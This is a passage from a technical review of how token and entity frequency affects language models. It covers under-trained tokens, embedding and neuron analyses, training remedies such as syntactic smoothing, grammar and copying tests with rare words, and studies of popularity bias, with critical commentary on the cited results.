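| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |
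| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.3% |

Pythia and OLMo use essentially the same tokenizer, which its developers built from the Pile, the text collection that Pythia trained on. OLMo trained on different data and had about 13 times as many under-trained tokens as Pythia. GPT-J had three times as many as GPT-2, whose tokenizer it shares. A lack of training examples explains this pattern better than any effect of the first training steps. It isn't a complete explanation, since Gemma 2B had four times as many under-trained tokens as Gemma 7B with the same vocabulary.

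Most rare tokens are not this severely under-trained. Even in Qwen1.5, the repetition test confirmed fewer than 2% of the vocabulary as under-trained, although a token can pass the test and still have a poor representation.

### Extra embedding tables

For tokens that do have examples, Jaiswal and colleagues derived a limit on how much gradient reaches the input embedding. They measured the total signal by adding up the squared length of the gradient over all training steps:

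expected signal ≤ number of steps × token frequency × batch size × G²

G² is an upper limit on the squared gradient in any batch. The formula assumes that each position in a batch is an independent draw.

Their estimate of 1/100,000 in the previous section applies this limit to two tokens from a Wikipedia corpus of about 120 million tokens. It assumes that the common token's gradient never falls below a fixed minimum when the token is present.

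The estimate doesn't follow from these assumptions. Its last step uses an approximation that holds only if both tokens are absent from most batches, but the common token would occur about 136 times in every batch of 16,384 tokens. Without the approximation, the same assumptions give a limit of about 0.0014. The true ratio may well be smaller, since 136 occurrences usually produce a larger gradient than a single occurrence, but the proof doesn't establish that.

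A realistic training run also has more than one example of the rare token. At that frequency, it would occur about 1,660 times in the 200 billion tokens that Jaiswal and colleagues trained on. They also used Adam, which removes much of the difference in gradient size.

In an ordinary billion-parameter model, rare tokens had shorter input embeddings than common ones. The embeddings of rare tokens continued to shrink during training, while those of common tokens grew. But weight decay alone could produce this pattern, and normalization makes an embedding's length matter less.

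Their alternative design, TIDE, gives each token several additional embeddings, stored in separate tables. At every layer, the model adds a weighted mixture of these embeddings to the vector at the token's position. The mixture includes an empty entry, which lets the layer ignore the tables.

With eight tables, the loss fell by 0.704 nats, or 9.0%, on the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.068 nats, or 2.4%, on the most common tenth. Every group in between also improved, so rare tokens did not gain at the expense of common ones. The model also relied more on the tables for rare tokens. In the last layer, the tables received 47% of the weight for the rarest tenth and 11% for the most common tenth.

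Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the improvement to additional gradient, since every occurrence of a token now trains several embeddings. But these embeddings all learn from the same occurrences. The eight tables also add about 2.1 billion parameters to a model that had roughly one billion, and the paper doesn't compare the result with an ordinary model of the same total size. The improvement could therefore come from the extra capacity to store information about individual tokens.

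TIDE learned considerably more about rare tokens than the ordinary model did from the same amount of text. The shortage of examples therefore can't account for all of the ordinary model's loss on rare tokens.

### Neurons that matter for rare tokens

Token frequency also leaves traces in how the network computes. The feed-forward layers contain thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the product to the model's running result. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) searched GPT-2 and Pythia for neurons with an unusually large effect on rare tokens.

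Liu and colleagues tested the neurons in the last feed-forward layer one at a time by replacing each neuron's activation with its average value and measuring how much the loss on rare tokens rose or fell. The test text contained 25,088 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. They excluded the very rarest tokens because their results were erratic, then counted tokens as rare if their frequency was below the 15th percentile. The findings therefore don't apply to tokens that hardly occur at all, like those in the previous subsections.

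When neurons were ranked by their effect on rare tokens, about 1% of them, at the top, had a much larger effect than the rest of the ranking would predict. Below this group, a neuron's effect fell as a power of its rank, and most neurons had almost no effect. The ranking for common tokens had no such group at the top. This pattern appeared in three sizes of GPT-2 and three of Pythia.

The exceptional neurons' activations also tended to vary together. In Pythia-2.8B, capturing 95% of the variation took 72% as many dimensions as neurons, compared with 89% for randomly chosen neurons. The differences in the other models were smaller or similar.

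Whether these neurons form a separate module is less clear. Liu and colleagues measured modularity, which is high when neurons split into groups that share much more information within the group than outside it. Exceptional neurons scored 0.27 to 0.39, and random ones scored 0.15 to 0.19. Liu and colleagues concluded that the exceptional neurons do not form distinct clusters, because the difference was statistically significant in only one of five models. But the exceptional neurons scored higher in all five, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no difference. The conference abstract of *Distributed Specialization* reports much lower scores, 0.05 to 0.11 for exceptional neurons and 0.04 to 0.09 for random ones.

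Liu and colleagues found no special route through attention. Removing a single attention head changed the activity of the exceptional neurons only slightly, and no more than removing a random head did. Removing all the heads in a layer cut their activity by 45% to 50%. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were very similar, with a correlation of 0.89. This is weak evidence against a lasting difference in attention to them. However, testing the attention account would require comparing the exposure of a common and a rare token in the same context, which the study did not do.

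An earlier study by the same researchers, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), followed Pythia through training. At first, no neurons stood out from the general ranking. The exceptional group emerged gradually and became more distinct late in training. It contained both neurons that raised the probability of rare tokens and neurons that lowered it. The earlier study used a looser definition of rarity, so its numbers are not directly comparable.

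This development doesn't look like a remnant of an early disadvantage, which should fade as rare tokens catch up. The neurons also don't have to be a sign of poor learning. A good model must recognize when a rare word is likely, for example in a list of surnames, and a few neurons that raise or lower the probabilities of many rare tokens together would be a sensible way to do that. Removing them would affect rare tokens more than common ones even if the model predicted both correctly.

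### Facts and circuits

The number of examples may also determine how a model represents a piece of knowledge. A model represents a relation linearly if one simple matrix operation can turn its vector for a subject, such as a country, into its vector for the matching object, such as the capital. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that linear representations form in OLMo and GPT-J only when subjects and objects occur together more often than a certain threshold.

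That is a lasting difference tied to the amount of data, but it concerns pairs of words. A capital and its country might both be common words that seldom occur together. A threshold also doesn't show whether the model knows the less frequent facts in another form.

For a simple skill, by contrast, frequency seems not to change the computation itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. The model sees six random words, then ten others, then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. All the words in a sequence came from the same frequency band, and the main experiment matched the bands for word length so that frequency was the main difference between them.

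A search algorithm was then used to find the circuit for the task, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that is enough to perform it. It removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the predictions. The study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using four frequency bands and a mixture of them.

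The circuits initially seemed to depend on frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for less frequent words contained more connections. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the lowest frequency band kept 3.2% of all connections, and those for the highest kept 2.5%. Circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-410M, two circuits from the same band shared 44.6% of their combined connections on average, compared with 43.0% for two from different bands.

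But connections that appeared in only one band's circuits were useful in every band. Adding them to the core of connections that all bands shared improved accuracy, and the average improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% of the improvement on the band they came from. In the models above 70 million parameters, connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping tests also showed that internal activations were interchangeable between bands.

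One result initially suggested otherwise. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with less frequent words reached 92.1% accuracy on more frequent words, while circuits found with more frequent words reached only 71.7% on less frequent ones. The study attributes this gap to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits. In a second task, choosing between "is" and "are" to match a noun, the difference reversed in four of the five models.

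To check the method, the study trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. The same analysis detected that the models used different components for the two rules, so it can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

These results are compatible with the exceptional neurons in *Distributed Specialization*, because the circuit analysis treats each feed-forward layer as one component and cannot detect whether different neurons within it matter for different tokens. The analysis also left the lowest of its original frequency bands out of the main comparison because too few words remained after filtering. On simple tasks, however, there is good evidence that a model uses the same mechanism for moderately rare words as for common ones.

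### Sharing the training signal among similar words

If rare tokens are learned poorly because they have too few examples, examples of similar words might help. Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024) changed the training target to use such examples in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*. Ordinary training assigns the whole target to the correct token, while syntactic smoothing assigns part of it to other tokens that tend to occur as the same part of speech. When the target is "fog", training also slightly pushes up the probability of a rare noun.

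They tested it on a small eight-layer transformer that fills in missing words, trained on 10 million tokens. To measure frequency bias, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. The model is correct when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher likelihood. Frequency bias is the model's accuracy on pairs where the grammatical sentence has the more frequent words, minus its accuracy on pairs where the ungrammatical sentence does. The measure excludes pairs in which the frequencies are close.

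The table also shows the average similarity between the model's internal vectors for random words (100 would mean identical directions) and the model's accuracy over all sentence pairs. In the last three rows, smoothing strength fell steadily to zero during training.

| Training target | Share given to other tokens | Frequency bias, points | Similarity of vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
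| Ordinary | 0% | 9.8 | 51.3 | 71.4% |
| Equal shares for all other tokens | 20% | 5.5 | 40.2 | 73.2% |
| Equal shares for all other tokens | 50% | 2.7 | 40.3 | 73.0% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 20% | 2.9 | 39.7 | 73.2% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 50% | −0.2 | 33.8 | 72.1% |
| Syntactic, falling to zero | 20% at first | 7.4 | 39.9 | 71.9% |
| Syntactic, falling to zero | 50% at first | 5.7 | 34.5 | 72.3% |
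| Syntactic, falling to zero | 80% at first | 5.2 | 31.0 | 72.2% |

Syntactic smoothing at 50% removed the measured bias without reducing overall accuracy on the grammar test. After further training on four other language tasks, this model scored 2.4 points lower than the ordinary one on one task, about the same on another and slightly higher on the other two. Diehl Martinez and colleagues did not report separate losses for common tokens, so it is uncertain whether smoothing worsens ordinary prediction. In preliminary tests, keeping the share at 80% throughout training made predictions considerably worse.

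Most of the reduction in bias did not require knowledge about parts of speech. Sharing 50% of the probability equally among all other tokens lowered the bias from 9.8 to 2.7 points. Both methods train the model to give rare tokens more probability than they have in the data, which reduces any preference for common words whether or not the model understands the rare ones better. Some preference for common words is also legitimate, since a sentence with a rarer word is usually less likely, even if it is grammatical.

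In the table, the bias and the crowding of vectors had a correlation of 0.73 across models and training stages. But the model with the least crowded vectors (a score of 31.0) still had a bias of 5.2 points, while the model without bias had more crowded vectors (33.8). Spreading out a model's vectors therefore isn't enough to make it neutral towards frequency.

Frequency bias returned as the smoothing faded, which suggests that the ordinary training target keeps producing it and that models don't just inherit it from their first steps. But the bias did not return to its original level, so the extra signal for rare tokens may have had some lasting benefit. The experiment can't show whether that benefit came from the early phase, because smoothing continued until close to the end. A better test would stop smoothing after the first tenth of training and then continue with the ordinary target.

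## Do trained models favour common words and well-known entities more than the evidence warrants?

Frequency can affect a model's internal representations without distorting its behaviour. Even a model that accurately matches the statistics of its training data will prefer common words when the context leaves room for doubt, so the best tests of whether a model exaggerates this preference use tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on frequency.

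### Grammar with rare words

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) extends BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs like those Diehl Martinez and colleagues used. A model should prefer "this book" to "these book", for example, and guessing scores 50%. For each of BLiMP's 67 types of contrast, *FreqBLiMP* adds 1,000 pairs at each of three levels of word frequency. The median noun, verb or adjective occurs about 11 times per million words at the most common level and once per 14 million at the rarest.

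The researchers tested seven base models, which had no training after the initial text-prediction stage. Sentence probability fell almost steadily as the words became rarer. Log-probability per word was on average 2.58 lower in the rarest group than in the most common. Even a perfect predictor would show a large fall, so accuracy is the better test.

Accuracy hardly changed, averaging 77.5% with the most common words and 76.0% with the rarest. Individual models lost between 0.6 and 2.6 points. When White and Arase instead asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable, the average loss was 2.8 points, excluding one model that could barely do this task.

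The small average hides large differences between types of contrast. The table shows averages for six of the base models, using sentence probabilities.

| Contrast | What the model must know | Accuracy, common words | Change with the rarest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, first type | Whether the verb takes an object | 79.9% | −14.1 points |
| Passive, second type | Whether the verb takes an object | 81.3% | −9.6 points |
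| Which noun "himself" or "herself" refers to | The noun's gender | 65.3% | −9.9 points |
| Gender agreement | The noun's gender | 97.4% | −7.5 points |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | Singular and plural endings | 65.5% | +9.1 points |

A model can learn agreement from almost any noun and verb, because the endings are visible. To learn that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object, it needs sentences that contain "flounce". So the losses seem to come from too few examples of particular words. A lasting handicap from the first training steps should have affected the other contrasts too, and later tuning can't be the cause because these are base models.

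Three native English speakers also did worse with rare words. White and Arase tested them on sentence pairs from eight types of contrast on which the models' accuracy had declined. When they felt able to decide, they chose the grammatical sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. The share of pairs they couldn't decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, increasingly because they didn't know the words. On the same pairs, the models' accuracy fell by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only pairs that at least two of the three people had judged as intended.

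The models also didn't need familiar word combinations. In the rarest sentences, 86.3% of the related word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occur together in a large corpus of American English, compared with 17.7% in the most common ones.

However, the two sentences in a pair contain similarly rare words, so a general preference for common words would mostly cancel out. The results show that rare words seldom cause a model to misjudge grammar, but they can't rule out amplification. Diehl Martinez and colleagues' frequency-bias measure is more direct, because it includes pairs in which the grammatical sentence has the rarer words. Applying it to large models would be more informative than testing them on pairs in which both sentences contain rare words.

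### Copying a token from the context

Copying is a cleaner test because the context supplies the answer. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia models ten random tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first ten again. The next token should be the target, however rare it is.

They drew the tokens from successive bands of 1,000 entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding merges frequent sequences first, so later entries are usually rarer tokens. Accuracy fell towards the later bands at every model size they tested. The correlation between band position and accuracy was −0.70 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and −0.76 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

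The gap was widest when copying first appeared, at about step 1,000. It then narrowed but levelled off above zero at around step 20,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. It was about the same size in all models with at least 410 million parameters.

A simple learning lag doesn't explain this plateau, since the model had seen each rare token about seven times as often by the end of training as it had by step 20,000. A shortage of examples isn't an obvious explanation either, because at the frequencies in the web text described earlier, even an average token from the rarest third of the text would occur about 2 million times in a run as long as Pythia's.

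But position in the vocabulary is an imperfect measure of frequency, and these bands differ in other ways. Models copied common whole words with 98.6% to 99.9% accuracy, better than tokens from any band, including the earliest. The earliest band should contain many of the most frequent tokens, so frequency can't be the only factor. One possible reason is that the bands contain word fragments and symbols, which rarely appear in random order in ordinary text.

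*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that Pythia uses much the same components to copy common and moderately rare words. The two results are compatible if a shared copying mechanism works less reliably with rare tokens, perhaps because their embeddings are less distinct.

This is the best evidence so far that rarity can hurt a model even when the context determines the answer. It does not show amplification, because Niu and colleagues measured how often the models chose the right token, and the wrong tokens may have been just as rare as the right ones. To show a preference for common tokens, the researchers would have to record which wrong tokens the models chose. Later tuning played no part in the result, but the experiment can't separate the effects of training order, the optimizer and weight decay.

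### Rewording the question

Lu and colleagues also kept the right answer fixed when they reworded mathematics problems. The benefit of common wording didn't shrink in larger models, and in the Qwen2.5 family it rose from 5.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 7.6 at 72 billion. On a set of commonsense questions, the benefit was only about two points in each of the three models tested.

Complexity is still a likely cause, because the problems with rarer wording were about two school grades harder to read by a standard readability formula. In a translation task, Lu and colleagues compared 144 pairs of sentences with equally deep grammatical structure, and the versions with more common wording still scored 4.8 BLEU points higher. This comparison controls for the depth of sentence structure but not for the difficulty of the words.

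DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on commonly worded English for 99 of 100 target languages, but its translations were compared with reference translations of the original sentences. A faithful translation of an ornate paraphrase loses points because the reference is plain. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning, such as one that replaced "child abuse or trauma" with "child exploitation or mental harm".

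The appendix of *Adam's Law* contains a proof that more common wording tends to have a lower loss. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Token frequencies follow Zipf's law.
2. The model's average probability for each token is close to the token's true frequency, within a margin that can depend on its rank.
3. Context changes a sentence's average loss by no more than a certain amount, which can differ between sentences.
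4. The frequency of a sentence is the geometric mean of the frequencies of its tokens, regardless of their order.

Ignoring context, the loss on the token with rank r is then:

loss = s × ln r + C, within the margin of error

Here s is the exponent in Zipf's law and C is a constant. The more common of two tokens is certain to have the lower loss only if the difference in s × ln r is greater than the two margins combined. With s = 1, tokens ranked 100 and 1,000 differ by 2.3 nats, so the more common one has the lower loss even if both probabilities are wrong by a factor of three. Tokens ranked 1,000 and 1,100 differ by only 0.1 nats, and errors of 5% in each probability can reverse the order. For whole sentences, the difference in frequency must exceed the margins plus the allowance for context, and that allowance alone can easily be larger than the difference.

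The second assumption keeps the model's probabilities close to the true frequencies, so the proof describes a model that reproduces the skew in its data without amplifying it. The proof also concerns the loss on the prompt rather than the accuracy of the answer. The grammar tests show that a model can assign a sentence a very low probability and still judge it correctly.

Kim and colleagues changed the training text instead of the prompt. They scored documents in a web corpus by how well their words matched the word frequencies of seven benchmarks, then trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on selections that kept between 20% and 100% of the corpus, using 70 billion tokens for each model. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy between the benchmarks' word frequencies and those of the selected text. Accuracy on four other benchmarks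 showed no such trend.

This is good evidence that a model's abilities depend on which words its training text contains, since the amount of training and the model design stayed the same. But documents that share a benchmark's words also tend to share its topics, so the improvement may come from relevant content rather than word frequency. The experiment also doesn't test whether models predict common words more often than their frequency in the training text warrants.

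### Probabilities compared with a known distribution

In an artificial language, the experimenter knows the true probability of every sequence and can compare it with the probability a model assigns. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on sequences sampled from such languages. Both gave sequences from the language too little probability on average, and the shortfall was larger for rare sequences. They gave too much probability to ill-formed sequences made by altering rare ones.

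Some shortfall on average is unavoidable. If P is the true probability of a sequence and Q is the model's, then:

average of ln(P / Q) over sequences from the language = divergence between P and Q

The divergence is zero for a perfect model and positive for any other, so every imperfect model underestimates the probability of sampled sequences on this logarithmic average, even if it has no preference for common ones. The error also grows with rarity, which does suggest such a preference. If a model gave common sequences 90% of their true probability and rare ones 50%, its ratio of common to rare probabilities would be 1.8 times the true ratio.

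That would be amplification in a relative sense, although the missing probability seems to go at least partly to malformed sequences. A rare sequence can also consist entirely of common tokens, so the result is weak evidence about individual rare tokens. Later tuning can't explain the missing probability, but a shortage of examples could, because most rare sequences appear in the training data once or never and the model has to estimate their probability from similar ones. The optimizer may also contribute, as it did to the under-prediction of rare tokens in Kar's small models.

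The true distribution of natural text is unknown, so a model's low confidence on rare tokens is hard to interpret. In *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models*, Parashar, Chagi and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Across about 500 million tokens from reasoning datasets, the models gave correct rare tokens less probability than correct common ones. The difference was greatest when most of the text was masked, and rare tokens became comparatively easy to predict when most of it was visible.

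A perfect predictor would show the same pattern, so the study gives no evidence that the models favour common tokens too much.

### From rare tokens to obscure entities

Much of the evidence for popularity bias concerns entities, such as people, places and products. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three earlier studies. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) linked success on numerical questions to the frequency of terms in the training text. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models learn common facts much more readily than rare ones, and that larger models improve mainly on the common ones. Mallen and colleagues (2023) measured fame by Wikipedia page views and found that models recall facts about famous entities more accurately.

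These results are about knowledge, and a difference in the number of examples is enough to explain them. Guessing a famous name isn't necessarily a bias either, because when a model doesn't know the answer, the most frequent answer to similar questions is a sensible guess. The optimizer may also matter, since SGD, Adam and Muon differed greatly on rare facts in the earlier experiments with invented people.

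An entity can be rare even when the tokens in its name are common. The name of a village called New Hope consists of two common words, but the training text may mention the village only five times. The tokens have well-trained embeddings, while the model has to learn facts about the village from those few mentions. Conversely, a famous entity can have a name that contains a rare token, if the text usually refers to the entity by another name.

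Token-level theory explains only part of how models handle entities. An obscure name may contain rare tokens whose embeddings and output rows were learned slowly. But the facts that connect a name to a birthplace or an author are stored largely in parameters that many tokens share. The amplification theorem in *LLM Biases* doesn't cover these facts, because it concerns the attention given to tokens in a user's history.

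### Famous wrong answers

Abdallah and colleagues kept each question and its correct answer fixed and varied how famous the wrong options were. They had GPT-4o generate 20 wrong answers for each question and measured the fame of each by its Wikipedia page views. In the "popular trap", the wrong options are the three most famous candidates, all more famous than the correct answer. In the reverse condition, the correct answer is the most famous option. The table shows accuracy on 874 questions that require combining several facts.

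| Model | Random wrong options | Popular trap | Correct answer most famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

All four smaller models did slightly better in the popular trap than when the correct answer was the most famous option, the opposite of what we would expect if fame attracted them. This doesn't rule out a bias, because famous wrong answers often fit the question less well and are easier to dismiss. The reverse condition is also a weaker test than it seems, because Abdallah and colleagues used the random options when a question had too few obscure wrong answers. This may have happened often, since about half of the correct answers were themselves obscure.

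The two commercial models lost 6.4 and 7.4 points in the trap, which would be good evidence of a bias if the figures were reliable, but at least some of the reported figures must be wrong. The correct answer in the trap is always the least famous of the four options. Claude reportedly chose it 58.7% of the time, so it can have chosen one of the two most famous options at most 41.3% of the time, but the reported figure is 50.5%. The figures for Gemini and OpenAI's o1-mini conflict in the same way.

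Abdallah and colleagues rely mainly on other measures. Across the 22 open models, being correct and choosing a famous option had an average correlation of −0.86 in the trap. This is largely a result of the design. Every wrong option is more famous than the correct one, so even random guessing would produce a strong negative correlation. They also report that 99.8% of errors on questions the models could answer without options went to a more famous option, but the trap has no other wrong options to choose.

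About 29% of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reverse condition. This shows that the options affected the answer, but not that fame was responsible. The four smaller models in the table were slightly more accurate overall in the trap, so they must have answered slightly more questions correctly only in the trap than only in the reverse condition.

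One measure suggests a bias toward famous options. In the trap, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose one of the two most famous options 66% of the time, compared with the 46% expected if its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. But when the wrong options were random, it chose one of the two most famous 49.9% of the time, almost exactly chance. It is unclear why fame should matter in one case and not the other.

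Their proposed remedy, which lowers the probability of famous options, raised accuracy in the trap by 21 to 34 points in four models. Always choosing the least famous option would score 100% there, so this gain isn't evidence of a bias either.

The multiple-choice format also separates fame from output-token frequency. The models answer with A, B, C or D, and the correct answer's position is random, so a preference for a famous name can't come from the output rows of the name's tokens. Any real effect must come from how the model processes the names or recalls facts about them. The experiment varied the options, not the training, so it can't show whether such an effect began early in training or came from the number of training examples.

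### Counting mentions in the training text

Page views are only a proxy for how often an entity appears in a model's training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions directly in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organizations, works of art and products) and kept the 200 most and 200 least mentioned of each type. They then asked the models which of two entities was more popular and combined the answers into a ranking.

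The table shows how closely each ranking matched the number of mentions, averaged over the five types. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Entities | Wikipedia page views | OLMo, 7 billion parameters | OLMo, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| 200 most mentioned | 0.408 | 0.450 | 0.509 |
| 200 least mentioned | 0.101 | 0.283 | 0.308 |

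The values for all entities are high mostly because the entities come from the two extremes of frequency. A ranking that put every frequently mentioned entity above every rarely mentioned one, but was random within each group, would score 0.75. The lower values within the groups are better evidence. They suggest that the models' rankings only roughly match how often the training text mentioned each entity, and that the larger model's ranking is slightly more accurate.

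Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow mentions more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. The correlations in the table can't establish this, because they relate the judgements and Wikipedia popularity to mentions but not to each other.

More importantly, the models were answering a question about popularity, and someone who knew accurately what is popular would also rank often-mentioned entities higher. The models would show a bias only if fame influenced their answers to questions where it is irrelevant, such as which of two rivers is longer. The number of examples naturally explains these rankings, and the study didn't examine when in training they formed. Both models had also received instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, so the effect of pretraining alone is uncertain.

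### Narrowing after pretraining

Even a model with accurate probabilities can produce text that overuses common words, depending on how software selects each token. If the model gives "tea" a probability of 60% and "mead" 40%, always choosing the more likely word produces tea every time. Lowering a setting called temperature has a less extreme effect. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so at a temperature of 0.5, tea's share rises from 60% to 69%. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that how well generated text fits Zipf's law depends on this setting. Counting words in a model's output can therefore show whether its probabilities favour common words too much only if the temperature is 1 and no filter removes unlikely tokens.

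Tuning after pretraining can change a model's probabilities. In White and Arase's grammar test, instruction tuning lowered Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 77.4% to 58.9%, averaged over the three frequency levels, when they measured it by comparing sentence probabilities. But when they asked the tuned model directly, its accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 81.1% for the base model. The tuned model's sentence probabilities no longer reflected its ability to recognize correct grammar well, so a tuned model's probabilities are poor evidence of what pretraining did to rare words.

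*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also attributes the one-sided book reviews it reports mainly to tuning. Tuning can have this effect even if the relevant words were equally common in pretraining. To attribute narrow output to token frequency, researchers would have to show that the base model's output at a temperature of 1 is narrower than its training text.
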